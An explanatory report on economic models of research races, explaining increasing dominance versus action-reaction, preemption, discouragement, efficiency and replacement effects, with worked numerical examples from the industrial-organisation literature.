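# Increasing dominance and action-reaction in economic models of research races

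## What the models ask and the terms they use

In economics, a research race is a contest in which two or more firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the reward, usually a patent. The theory took shape in the late 1970s within industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and why some markets have one seller and others have many. Research takes years, and one firm usually gets closer to the discovery than its rival along the way. The firm behind may cut its research budget because its chance of winning has fallen, or raise it to catch up. The firm ahead may keep up its effort or ease off. These choices determine whether early leads last, and so whether a single firm comes to dominate the industry. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether early leads will last among the companies competing to build the most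 capable systems.

### A race of two steps

*Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Vickers, 1985), describes a small race in which two firms compete for one prize. Each firm has two steps of research to complete, and the first to complete both takes the whole prize. At every moment, each firm chooses how hard to work. Harder work brings the next step sooner on average, but the exact date is uncertain, and doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The question is which firm spends more once one has finished its first step and the other has not.

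In Vickers's solution, the leader works harder than the follower. With the prize set at 1 and time counted in years, a leader one step from the end works at a rate of 0.378 steps a year, and a follower two steps from the end works at 0.250. The yearly cost is half the square of the rate, so the leader spends about 7 per cent of the prize each year and the follower about 3 per cent. The probability that the leader completes the next step first, and so wins the race, is 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.250), or about 60 per cent. If the follower completes a step first, each firm has one step left and an even chance of winning. A one-step lead therefore gives the leader an overall chance of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 80 per cent.

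The figure of 0.378 is a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a discovery happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A leader with that hazard rate who has not succeeded by the end of February has roughly a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in March.

The leader works harder because completing a step raises its continuation value by more. A firm's continuation value is what it expects to earn, net of future costs, from its current position onward. Each firm raises its effort until the last bit costs as much as it brings in, and under Vickers's cost rule this makes effort equal to the gain in continuation value from completing a step. When the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader's next step would raise its continuation value from 0.622 of the prize to 1, a gain of 0.378. The follower's next step would draw it level, where each firm's value is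 0.333. That is a gain of 0.250 from its current 0.083. The follower gains less because drawing level only takes it into another expensive round, in which both firms have one step left and work at a rate of 0.667, the highest in the race.

The solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that depend only on the current positions and are best replies to each other from every position. Because only current positions count, the follower works at 0.250 whether it fell behind last week or three years ago. Requiring best replies from every position rules out bluffs. A leader might threaten to spend ten times the prize if its rival ever drew level, but carrying out the threat would hurt the leader, so the follower has no reason to believe it.

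### Two names and several meanings

The names for the two patterns come from Vickers (1986), *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations*, which is about an industry where firms have repeated opportunities to innovate. Either one firm extends its technological lead and becomes increasingly dominant, or leadership keeps changing hands, which is called "action-reaction".

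Vickers's thesis from the year before defines the terms more exactly. In its model, two firms make the same product at different costs and compete for a patent on a cheaper technology, which will make the winner the low-cost firm. Increasing dominance means that the firm that already has lower costs is the favourite to win, and action-and-reaction means that the high-cost firm is. Both definitions are about which firm wins, not which spends more, but the difference hardly matters in this model because the patent always goes to the firm willing to pay more, as at an auction.

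The firm that spends more may not win if luck plays a part or if its rival's money buys more progress, and later authors have used the terms differently. Rasmusen's abandoned draft *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989) included both spending and winning in its description of increasing dominance, in which the leader "tries harder, and tends to remain the leader". Rasmusen called the choice between the patterns the Avis Question, after the car-hire company that advertised itself as the number two that tried harder. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, also treated whether the leader works harder and whether the gap widens as one question.

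Other definitions depend only on the outcome. In *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1987), action-reaction means that a rival replaces the current leader. *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races* (Delbono, 1989) allows for innovations too small to put the follower ahead, and so contrasts increasing dominance with a gradual "catching up". The clearest example is *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), which uses increasing dominance to mean that the leader's advantage grows on average. Both firms in Cabral's model spend the same fixed amount, but the gap still widens because the follower chooses a less promising line of research.

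To address the confusion, Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, distinguished "weak" increasing dominance, where leading firms invest more, from "strong" increasing dominance, where they also gain market share. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, complained in a footnote that authors still used both terms inconsistently, and chose investment as the test.

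From here on, this report uses the terms as Doraszelski does. Increasing dominance means that the firm ahead invests more than the firm behind, so its lead tends to grow. Action-reaction means that the firm behind invests more, so the lead tends to shrink or change hands. These are only tendencies, because the gap between the firms doesn't depend on investment alone.

Suppose that a leader spends 10 million a year and that each million adds 0.04 to its hazard rate, so that it completes an average of 0.40 steps a year. The follower spends 12 million, but its staff are less experienced and each million adds only 0.025, which comes to 0.30 steps a year. The follower spends a fifth more than the leader but still falls further behind, by an average of 0.10 steps a year. The leader has a 57 per cent chance (0.40 / 0.70) of completing the next step first. To keep the gap from growing, the follower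 would have to spend 16 million, because the leader's money is 1.6 times as productive. This race is a case of action-reaction on the investment test but shows increasing dominance on Cabral's test.

A leader could also outspend its rival while its lead shrinks. Athey and Schmutzler point out that a leader may use up the easy improvements, after which its investments achieve less than the follower's.

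### Models without a leader

The first models of research races could not address any of this, because no firm in them is ever ahead. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single payment at the start, which fixes its hazard rate for good. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 model, which Vickers sets beside Loury's, firms pay by the year until one of them succeeds, but each still chooses its rate of payment only once. In both models, the time a firm takes to succeed follows an exponential distribution, so a firm with hazard rate *x* has succeeded by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−xt).

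The exponential distribution has no memory. Let e^(−z) be the chance that *z* units of knowledge are too few to make the discovery. Suppose that a firm has already gathered *u* units without success. The chance that *z* more units will also be too few is

e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z),

which is exactly the chance that a newcomer with no knowledge faces. Ten years of failed research leave the firm where it stood on its first day, much as twenty failed throws of a die bring a six no nearer. A race of this kind is memoryless: past research does not affect the present chance of discovery. One firm may have worked for longer than the other, but it has no lead to defend.

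In Reinganum's (1982) *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, firms can change their effort over time and respond to each other's accumulated knowledge. In equilibrium, however, they ignore that knowledge, and their effort depends only on the date, rising as the game's final date approaches. Vickers traced the rise partly to an oddity in the model, which discounts future costs, as economists normally do, but not the prize. When Vickers treated the two alike and pushed the final date into the distant future, effort settled at the constant rate of Lee and Wilde's much simpler model.

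Economists had built these models for other purposes, such as finding out how the number of competitors affects research. (As competitors join, each firm does less research in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's.) Vickers still concluded that "properly speaking, they are not models of races", because past effort matters in a race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) had already complained that most earlier studies predicted vigorous competition right up to the discovery and considered only research in which past work has no effect on the current chance of success.

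### Races and tugs-of-war

The usual remedy is to divide the research into steps. Work on any single step remains memoryless, but completed steps stay completed, so counting them shows who is ahead. In a multi-stage race, the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. In a tug-of-war, the winner is the first firm to get a fixed number of steps ahead of its rival. If two firms trade successes evenly for ten years, both end up close to the finish in a multi-stage race, but back where they began in a tug-of-war.

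A position in a multi-stage race therefore takes two numbers to describe, one for each firm's remaining steps, and the same lead can mean different things at different distances from the end. Vickers worked out the efforts for a race of three steps. With the prize again set at 1, they are:

| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of completing the next step first |
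|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 62% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 50% |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 71% |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 60% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |

The leader always works harder than the follower, but not always harder than it did before. A firm that moves from a one-step lead with two steps left to a two-step lead with one step left cuts its effort from 0.308 to 0.170, because its rival no longer puts pressure on it. Increasing dominance compares two firms at the same moment, so it can hold even when the leader slows down.

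In a tug-of-war, only the gap between the firms matters, and the solution is simpler. A leader that is *n* victories ahead works 2^n times as hard as its rival, so its chance of taking the next victory is 2/3 with a lead of one, 4/5 with a lead of two and 8/9 with a lead of three. Both firms' effort falls towards zero as the lead grows.

Vickers thought the tug-of-war was the less realistic model, since few real competitions take that form. He did not claim generality for the numerical results of the multi-stage race, which depend on the particular cost rule. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) later showed that the leader makes more effort in a one-dimensional race, where the gap between the competitors fully describes their position. They could show this for a two-dimensional race only under certain conditions.

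Economists have long disputed how far the result holds under other assumptions, and they have taken four main views of what a lead does. The first is that followers give up, because catching up would cost more than their remaining chance of winning is worth. In the extreme case, called ε-preemption, an arbitrarily small head start makes the rival drop out at once. The second is that leaders have more to gain, since a firm that keeps a market to itself usually earns more than two competitors earn together. The third is that experience compounds, so the firm that has done more so far can do the next piece of work more cheaply. The fourth, opposed to the other three, is that followers work harder, because a leader can rely on the knowledge it has already stored (the pure knowledge effect) while a follower has to make up the difference with new effort.

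## The view that followers give up

The extreme form of this view is ε-preemption, in which the follower gives up even if the leader's head start is tiny (ε is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small quantity). *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* proves this for two firms that are equally good at research. In later models, where firms can choose how hard to work, the follower usually carries on but with less effort.

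### How a month's head start can end a race

In the race that Fudenberg and colleagues use for the proof, a firm's hazard rate depends on its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research, and rises as experience builds up. Firms cannot choose their speed. At every moment a firm either pays a fixed running cost and gains experience, or quits for good. Let μ(t) be the firm's hazard rate at date t, V the value of the patent and c the yearly cost. A firm that is still racing at date t expects to earn μ(t)V − c a year at that point, so its expected profit from the whole race is

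∫ e^(−rt) S(t) [μ(t)V − c] dt,

where r is the discount rate and S(t) is the chance that nobody has made the discovery by date t. The firm loses money at first, because its hazard rate is low, and hopes to recover the losses later. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm racing alone would make a profit overall. Two firms that both stayed to the end would both make a loss, because a rival makes S(t) fall faster and the profitable later years become less likely to arrive.

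Suppose the patent is worth 10 million, research costs 1 million a year, and there is no discounting. A firm spends its first six years preparing, with no chance of a discovery, and after that its hazard rate is 0.5 a year. A lone firm that has finished preparing needs two more years on average, so it expects to earn 10 − 2 = 8 million from then on. Subtracting the 6 million spent on preparation leaves a profit of 2 million. If two firms finish preparing together, the discovery takes one more year on average, and each firm has an even chance of making it first. Each therefore expects to earn 5 − 1 = 4 million from then on, which is less than the 6 million it spent preparing.

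Now let one firm start a month before the other. If both stayed to the end, the follower would have a 48 per cent chance of winning. It quits on its first day all the same, and the reason comes from working backwards:

1. After about 22 months, the leader has so little preparation left to pay for that it would break even in a race to the end. What it has already spent is gone whatever it does. From this point it will stay in, even if the follower never leaves.
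2. The follower would need about 26 months of experience to break even in the same way, and it has only 21. Against a rival that is certain to stay, it would lose about 0.4 million by carrying on, so it quits.
3. Before month 22, the leader can foresee that the follower will be gone by then. It can count on a lone firm's profit, and so has no reason to quit earlier.
4. The follower can foresee all this too. Any money it spent before month 22 would be wasted, so it spends nothing.

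The general proof holds for any hazard rate that rises with experience. Suppose the leader might quit at some point in the race, and consider the last date at which it might. At that date the leader can at best break even against a rival that stays, so the follower, which has less experience, would make a loss by staying. Since the leader will never leave after that date, the follower must quit then. But then a leader still in the race just before that date would be about to have the race to itself, so it would not quit. There can therefore be no last date at which the leader might quit, so the leader never quits and the follower never enters.

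### What makes the follower quit

The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake. Both firms gain experience at the same speed, so a firm that starts a month late always stays a month behind. It could still make the discovery first by luck, but it could never become the more likely winner. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" only for a follower's move past the leader in knowledge or expected progress, not for winning by luck while still behind. They write that followers "must have some hope of becoming the favorite to remain active". In another of their examples, the follower quits at once even though firms can speed up, provided the leader can watch it closely enough to respond in time.

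For the follower to give up, the race must also be unprofitable when both firms stay in. If the preparation in the example took three years instead of six, each firm would expect to make about 1 million even with a rival in the race, and the follower would stay. The firms must also be unable to commit themselves in advance. If the follower could sign an unbreakable contract to continue until the discovery, the leader would face a certain loss by staying and would leave instead.

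Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion for a race that involves no luck. Two firms take turns spending money, and a given amount of spending moves a firm a known distance towards the finish. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Otherwise, the rival affects the winner's behaviour only at the start.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a simplified version. Each firm values the prize at between 6 and 7. On its turn, a firm can stay where it is, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. Suppose both firms are three steps from the finish. The firm that moves first takes one step at a time and wins at a total cost of 3, while its rival never moves. After the first step, the leader has two steps left and the rival has three. The rival cannot finish in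 a single turn, and if it moved, the leader would respond by taking its last two steps at once, so the rival would lose whatever it had spent.

The leader must be able to carry out this threat, even though it never has to. Osborne points out that a limit on a firm's debts can therefore change the outcome even if the firm would never have reached it. Suppose the firm moving first can never owe more than 3, which is enough to pay for three single steps but not for a double step. The rival can now answer the first step with a single step, wait while the leader takes another, and finish with a double step. It spends 5 on a prize worth more than 6. The firm with the debt limit foresees this and does not start, so its rival wins.

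Which firm is effectively ahead in this kind of race depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it turns money into progress. Vickers worked out a case in which progress grows as a power of spending and the firms take turns in very quick succession. If progress grows with the square root of spending and the firms discount at the same rate, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up.

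In both models, the follower drops out because the leader can make sure of staying in front. Nobody can go any faster in the race with experience, and in the race with turns the leader can respond to any sprint by sprinting too. Osborne's follower has no chance of winning when it gives up, while the follower in the race with experience may drop out even though its chance of winning is almost even.

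### A race in which the follower can get lucky

Fudenberg and colleagues then divided the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary discovery, which everyone can see, before it can begin work on the patentable one. A follower leapfrogs its rival if it completes the first stage before the rival does, because it is then closer to the patent.

The simplest case has a constant hazard rate within each stage. Suppose the patent is still worth 10 million and the second stage resembles the last part of the earlier example, with a cost of 1 million a year and a hazard rate of 0.5. A firm alone in the second stage then expects to earn 8 million, and two firms there expect 4 million each. The first stage costs 3 million a year and also has a hazard rate of 0.5. Once one firm has completed the first stage, the other would have to spend 3 million a year to reach a position worth 4 million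 at a hazard rate of 0.5. The expected gain is only 2 million a year, so the second firm quits.

The calculation is different while both firms are still in the first stage. The first to finish it will have the second stage to itself, which is worth 8 million. Each firm is therefore paying 3 million a year for a chance at that prize worth 4 million a year, so both compete, even though each would lose half a million on average if both were certain to stay to the end. A lead still drives out the rival, but now only if the leader has completed a stage.

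Neither firm can be ahead within a stage in this example. To bring back the head start, Fudenberg and colleagues let the hazard rate rise with experience in the first stage and kept it constant in the second. There is then a critical amount of first-stage experience. A firm that has less than this when its rival completes the stage gives up. A firm that has more carries on, because it is likely to complete the stage soon itself. Depending on the costs, the prize and the hazard rates, one of three things happens to the firm that began second:

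- It quits at the start, as in the race with a single stage.
- It races until the leader reaches the critical amount of experience, and quits then if neither firm has completed the first stage.
- It races to the end, unless the leader completes the first stage before the follower has gathered the critical amount of experience.

In the last two cases, the leader may also drop out if the follower makes the preliminary discovery early enough. Once the leader has gathered enough experience, the same discovery still puts the follower ahead, but the leader stays in the race. An early success can therefore be worth more to the follower than a late one.

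### When firms choose how hard to work

In all these races with random discoveries, a firm can only carry on at full speed or stop. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, a working paper that the *Economic Journal* published in 1987, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) objected that this restricts firms too severely. They kept the two stages and the random discoveries but let firms choose their hazard rate at every moment. Each increase in the rate costs more than the one before. Work within each stage is memoryless, as in Vickers's race.

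The race can be in three kinds of position: neither firm has completed a stage, one has, or both have. Let p10 be the effort of a firm that has completed one stage when its rival has completed none, let V10 be its continuation value, and read the other subscripts in the same way. Take a prize of 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a yearly cost of p²/2, the cost rule that Vickers used for the race without discounting described earlier. The solution starts from the end. When both firms have one stage left,

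0.1 V11 = −p11²/2 + p11(1 − V11) + p11(0 − V11).

The left side is a year's interest on the value of the firm's position. The right side contains the firm's yearly cost, its chance of winning the prize, and its rival's chance of winning, which would leave the firm with nothing. As before, effort equals the gain in continuation value from a success, so p11 = 1 − V11. Substituting this gives 1.5 p11² − 0.9 p11 − 0.1 = 0, so p11 = 0.696 and V11 = 0.304.

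When one firm is ahead, there are two equations to solve together:

0.1 V10 = −p10²/2 + p10(1 − V10) + p01(V11 − V10), with p10 = 1 − V10

0.1 V01 = −p01²/2 + p01(V11 − V01) + p10(0 − V01), with p01 = V11 − V01

The leader stands to win the prize or to have its rival draw level. The follower stands to draw level or to lose. The start of the race has an equation of the same form:

0.1 V00 = −p00²/2 + p00(V10 − V00) + p00(V01 − V00), with p00 = V10 − V00

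The results are:

| Position | Effort | Yearly spending (share of prize) | Continuation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, each firm | 0.352 | 6.2% | 0.180 |
| Leader, one stage ahead | 0.469 | 11.0% | 0.531 |
| Follower, one stage behind | 0.249 | 3.1% | 0.055 |
| Level with one stage left, each firm | 0.696 | 24.2% | 0.304 |

After the first success, the leader raises its spending by about three-quarters and the follower halves its own. The leader completes the next stage first with probability 0.469 / (0.469 + 0.249), or 65 per cent. If the follower completes it first, each firm has an even chance of winning. The leader's overall chance of winning is therefore 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 83 per cent.

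The follower's slowdown is an example of the discouragement effect, in which a firm that is behind makes less effort because it needs more future effort to win. As in Vickers's race, drawing level would only lead to a more expensive round. If the follower does draw level, both firms speed up sharply. The value of the former leader's position has fallen from 0.531 to 0.304, so it has more to gain from finishing at once, and the former follower is now one success away from the whole prize. A faster rival also makes each firm work harder, because it has more to lose by waiting.

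Grossman and Shapiro proved that, for any cost rule of the kind they assumed, the leader outspends the follower and both speed up when the follower draws level. So the pattern in Vickers's numbers isn't limited to squared costs, at least in a two-stage race.

### Why the leader speeds up

Part of the leader's extra effort comes from the pure progress effect, which is the rise in a firm's effort as it nears the finish, whatever its rival does. Removing the rival from the example isolates this effect. The lone firm's effort rises from 0.272 in the first stage to 0.358 in the second.

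The lone firm speeds up as it completes stages because delay costs it more. With two stages left, its position is worth 0.370, and at a discount rate of 0.1, a year's delay costs a tenth of that. With one stage left, the position is worth 0.642, so a year's delay costs about 1.7 times as much. Under this cost rule, the firm's effort is √(2rV), where r is the discount rate and V is the current value of its position, so effort rises with every stage completed.

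Without discounting, the effect disappears, because a lone firm has no reason to hurry. In Vickers's race, a firm that takes the lead raises its effort only from 0.359 to 0.378 without discounting, but from 0.352 to 0.469 with a discount rate of 0.1. The follower's effort after falling behind is about 0.25 in both cases. Discounting therefore widens the gap in effort mainly by raising the leader's effort.

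A weaker rival also puts less pressure on the leader, which gives the leader a reason to slow down. Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race for a wide range of prizes, discount rates and costs to see which effect was stronger. In most cases where the follower stayed in, the leader sped up after its first success. It slowed down in a few cases where extra speed cost relatively little. The follower typically slows down in their model, and it never sped up in the simulations. But they also constructed an example, with only two possible speeds and no discounting, in which both firms go faster after the first success.

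A follower can still quit if merely staying in the race costs money. Suppose that each active firm in the worked example must also pay 4 per cent of the prize a year to keep its laboratory open. Catching up is now worth 0.272, but even at its most efficient speed the follower would expect to spend 0.283 to do so, so it quits as soon as it falls behind. Both firms still enter the race, working at 0.450 each, and the first to complete a stage continues alone at 0.439. The leader hardly changes its pace because losing its rival offsets the pure progress effect.

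In the longer contests of *Racing with Uncertainty*, both firms also work harder as the gap between them closes, at least when that gap alone describes their positions. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version with continuous progress and possibly unequal firms, also has a discouragement effect in some cases.

### How much of the lead comes from discouragement

The leader in the two-stage race has an 83 per cent chance of winning, mostly because it has less work left. If both firms always worked equally hard, the leader would complete the next stage first half the time and win half of the remaining races, for a total of 75 per cent. The difference in effort adds only about 8 percentage points, so the 83 per cent figure is weaker evidence that followers give up than it sounds.

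In Vickers's three-step race, his effort rates imply that a firm with two steps left wins 77 per cent of the time against a rival with three, compared with 69 per cent if both made equal effort. A two-step lead raises its chance to 94 per cent, compared with 88 per cent with equal effort. Discouragement makes leads safer in these races, but a follower that matched the leader's effort would still usually lose.

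A leader may prefer to give up its lead by selling its first-stage result to the follower, a possibility that Grossman and Shapiro considered. In the worked example, letting the follower draw level would cost the leader 0.531 − 0.304 = 0.227 of the prize, but would be worth 0.304 − 0.055 = 0.249 to the follower. Any price between the two would leave both better off, even though the leader's chance of winning would drop from 83 to 50 per cent. Both can gain because the follower avoids the cost of repeating the work and two laboratories reach the discovery sooner than one. In the simulations, such a sale was more attractive when firms were impatient, when extra speed was expensive or when the prize was small.

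A patent on the first-stage result would have the opposite effect, because it would legally force the follower out. The leader's position would then be worth 0.642, more than the combined value of the two firms' positions if they keep racing, which is 0.586. How long a lead lasts can therefore depend on licensing and patent rules as well as on the firms' willingness to work.

### Prizes for second place and unfinished work

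In all these models the winner takes the whole prize, and this assumption strongly affects whether a follower quits. In the first example, with its 10 million patent and one-month head start, suppose a firm still in the race when its rival succeeds could earn 5 million from a competing product. If both firms stay, the follower now expects a profit of about 0.4 million instead of a loss of 2.2 million. It therefore has no reason to leave, and ε-preemption fails. The same happens in this example whenever second place is worth more than about 4.2 million.

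The assumption has much less effect on which firm works harder. If the loser in Vickers's undiscounted two-step race receives 0.4 of the prize whether or not it keeps working, both firms are sure of at least 0.4 and race only for the other 0.6. Their efforts fall in proportion, to 0.227 for the leader and 0.150 for the follower, and the leader still wins 80 per cent of the time.

The treatment of unfinished work is harder to judge because it affects the follower in two ways. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, a leader that has spent five years on the second stage is no closer to finishing than on the day it began that stage, so a follower that completes the first stage erases the whole lead. If those five years counted, the follower would still be behind after completing the first stage, and would have less reason to try. But the leader could also ease off, relying on the knowledge it had already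 stored. In the race with a month's head start, experience does count from day to day, but the leader cannot ease off because its speed is fixed. Neither race lets a leader rely on unfinished work and ease off while a follower makes up the difference with new effort.

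## The view that leaders have more to gain, and the replacement effect against it

In the races described so far, both firms compete for the same prize, and the leader is the one closer to it. A firm can also be ahead because it already sells in the market that the discovery would change. This incumbent may be no closer to the next discovery than a newcomer, but the discovery is worth a different amount to each. The incumbent has a reason to invest more, because it has a monopoly to protect, but also a reason to invest less, because the new technology would displace its existing profits.

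### What one innovation is worth

Suppose buyers will pay P = 10 − Q per unit, where Q is the total quantity on sale. The incumbent is the only seller, and each unit costs it 6 to make. An innovation would cut that cost to 4, and the firm that patents it can keep others from using it. An entrant can enter the market only with the patent. If both firms sell, each chooses its quantity taking the other's as given, which economists call Cournot competition. A firm with unit cost *c* whose rival has unit cost *d* then sells (10 − 2c + d)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number.

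1. If nobody innovates, the incumbent sells 2 units at a price of 8 and earns 2 × (8 − 6) = 4.
2. If the incumbent gets the innovation, it sells 3 units at a price of 7 and earns 3 × (7 − 4) = 9.
3. If the entrant gets it, the entrant sells (10 − 8 + 6)/3 = 2.67 units and earns 7.11. The incumbent, still with a cost of 6, sells (10 − 12 + 4)/3 = 0.67 units and earns 0.44.

The value of the innovation to a firm is its profit with the innovation minus its profit without it:

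| Firm and situation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, if the entrant would otherwise get the innovation | 9 − 0.44 | 8.56 |
| Entrant | 7.11 − 0 | 7.11 |
| Incumbent, if nobody else would get it | 9 − 4 | 5 |

The incumbent values the innovation at 8.56 or at 5, depending on what would happen if it did nothing. If the entrant is sure to take any patent the incumbent passes up, the innovation is worth 8.56 to the incumbent and 7.11 to the entrant. The incumbent has more at stake because one firm alone would earn 9, while two firms would earn only 7.56 between them. This difference of 1.44 is the incumbent's extra incentive to innovate, known as the efficiency effect.

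When no rival threatens, the new process would raise the incumbent's profit from 4 to 9. This gain of 5 is less than the entrant's 7.11 because the new process displaces profits that the incumbent already earns. Kenneth Arrow identified this replacement effect in 1962, and Jean Tirole later named it, as Gilbert (2006) recounts in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation.

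### The incumbent outbids the entrant

Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated the patent race as an auction that the firm willing to spend the most on research is certain to win. In the example, the entrant will bid up to 7.11. The incumbent matches this bid, wins, and keeps 9 − 7.11 = 1.89, more than the 0.44 it would earn against a successful entrant. It keeps its monopoly but spends most of its profit defending it.

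An incumbent may even buy a patent it has no use for. Suppose the patented process also costs 6 a unit, so its only effect is to let the entrant into the market. The incumbent earns 4 alone, and two equal firms would earn 1.78 each. Keeping the entrant out is therefore worth 4 − 1.78 = 2.22 to the incumbent, while getting in is worth 1.78 to the entrant.

This advantage disappears if there are two such patents. The entrant needs only one, so the incumbent must win both, paying 1.78 each, or 3.56 in total, to protect profits of 2.22. Vickers showed that under these conditions an incumbent can afford to block only one route into the market. The result is also weaker when there are several incumbents. If two firms with costs of 6 already share the market, a third would reduce each firm's profit from 1.78 to 1. Each incumbent would pay at most 0.78 to prevent this, less than the 1 the entrant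 would pay, and would prefer that the other incumbent pay instead.

Another objection, made by Salant (1982) in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, is that the result depends on a hidden assumption that patents cannot be sold. An entrant that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent for any price between 7.11 and 8.56. If both firms expect a price of 8, winning the race is worth 8 to the entrant, which collects the price, and 8 to the incumbent, which avoids paying it. The efficiency effect then favours neither firm, and the one with lower research costs wins. Vickers thought that competition authorities would very probably block a sale that restored a monopoly, in which case the incumbent's advantage returns.

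### When discovery is uncertain

In an auction, the smallest difference in value decides the outcome. Reinganum replaced the auction with a memoryless race in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (working paper 1982, published 1983). Each firm chooses a hazard rate, and the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one of them makes the discovery. If the incumbent slows down a little, it is less likely to win, but unlike the entrant it has an old profit, which then lasts longer on average.

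Reinganum proved that the incumbent invests less than the entrant if the innovation is drastic. An innovation is drastic if its owner can charge the full monopoly price without competition from the old technology. In the example, a firm with a cost of 4 would like to charge 7, but a rival with a cost of 6 can undercut that price, so the innovation is not drastic. If the innovation cut the cost to 2, the monopoly price would be 6 and the old process would be worthless. Either firm would then earn 16 if it won and nothing if it lost, so there would be no efficiency effect and only the replacement effect would remain.

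For smaller innovations, both effects are present. To see how they combine, treat the profits in the example as yearly and let the patent last for ever. With a discount rate of 0.1, a profit of 9 a year is worth 90. Let x be the incumbent's hazard rate and y the entrant's, and let research cost 50 times the square of the rate each year. If W is the value of the incumbent's position and E the value of the entrant's, then

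0.1W = 4 − 50x² + x(90 − W) + y(4.4 − W), with 100x = 90 − W

0.1E = −50y² + y(71.1 − E) + x(0 − E), with 100y = 71.1 − E

These have the same form as the equations for the two-stage race, except that the incumbent also collects 4 a year while the race lasts. Substituting for W and E gives

50x² + 100x(y + 0.1) = 5 + 85.6y

50y² + 100y(x + 0.1) = 7.1 + 71.1x

The left sides have the same form, so the right sides show which firm has the stronger incentive. The incumbent's right side contains both of its values from the table, the 5 and the 8.56, which is now 85.6 because it lasts forever. The 85.6 is multiplied by the entrant's hazard rate, y. If the entrant is unlikely to succeed soon, y is close to zero and the incumbent's incentive comes mainly from the 5. The faster the entrant works, the higher y is and the more the 85.6 matters.

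The two right sides are equal when both hazard rates are 0.146, at which a firm working alone would need almost seven years on average. The incumbent works harder if research is cheap enough to make both firms faster than this, and the entrant works harder if research is expensive:

| Unit cost after the innovation | Yearly cost of research at hazard rate *x* | Incumbent's hazard rate | Entrant's hazard rate | Entrant's chance of winning |
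|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50x² | 0.550 | 0.511 | 48% |
| 4 | 500x² | 0.054 | 0.060 | 52% |
| 2 (drastic) | 50x² | 1.079 | 1.093 | 50.3% |
| 2 (drastic) | 500x² | 0.113 | 0.124 | 52% |

Reinganum proved that the entrant always works harder for the drastic innovation, but the difference hardly matters when discovery comes quickly, because the incumbent's old profits are about to end anyway. The odds stay close to even in all four cases. The efficiency effect guarantees that the incumbent wins in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, but here it gives the incumbent an advantage of less than 2 percentage points.

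Reinganum attributed the disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery to uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves also mattered, since their result implicitly assumes that the incumbent can commit its spending first. Vickers agreed that Reinganum's conclusion was overstated, and cited one of Gilbert and Newbery's examples, in which research involves no luck, the firms move at the same time, and the entrant is still more likely to win.

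In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro modeled an uncertain race in which the incumbent commits to its investment first and any number of outsiders can enter. The incumbent then invests more than any outsider. Outsiders keep joining until one more would make no profit, so extra research by the incumbent reduces the number that join but doesn't bring the discovery sooner. For the same reason, the incumbent can't prolong its old profits by holding back, so the replacement effect disappears.

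### When one innovation follows another

Increasing dominance and action-reaction are patterns over time, which a single race cannot show. Vickers therefore models a sequence of auctions between a low-cost and a high-cost firm, both already in the market. Each period begins with an auction for a technology better than any before it, so a high-cost firm that wins leapfrogs its rival.

The outcome depends on how fiercely the firms compete for customers. Keep the same demand, and suppose that the firms have unit costs of 6 and 6.5 and are bidding for a technology with a cost of 5.5. If they compete in quantities, the loser still earns something. If they compete in prices, the cheaper firm takes the whole market by charging just under its rival's cost, and the loser earns nothing. The single-period values are:

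| Form of competition | Joint profit if the high-cost firm wins | Joint profit if the low-cost firm wins | Value of winning to the high-cost firm | Value of winning to the low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 4.14 | 4.06 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| Prices | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The high-cost firm bids more and takes the lead under quantity competition, while the low-cost firm bids more and extends its lead under price competition. The first result holds only when the cost gap and the innovation are both fairly small. If the new technology had a cost of 4.5, the low-cost firm would bid more under quantity competition too, because winning would be worth 5.56 to it and 5.19 to its rival.

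In a sequence of auctions, each firm must also consider how today's result will affect later ones. Vickers proved that the high-cost firm wins every auction if joint profits in a period are always higher when the lagging firm is only one technology behind. The prospect of later auctions strengthens this pattern. The current leader will lose the next auction, but it will bid less to keep down a rival that is only slightly behind, so the winning price will be lower. At the other extreme, if the high-cost firm always earns nothing, the low-cost firm wins every auction.

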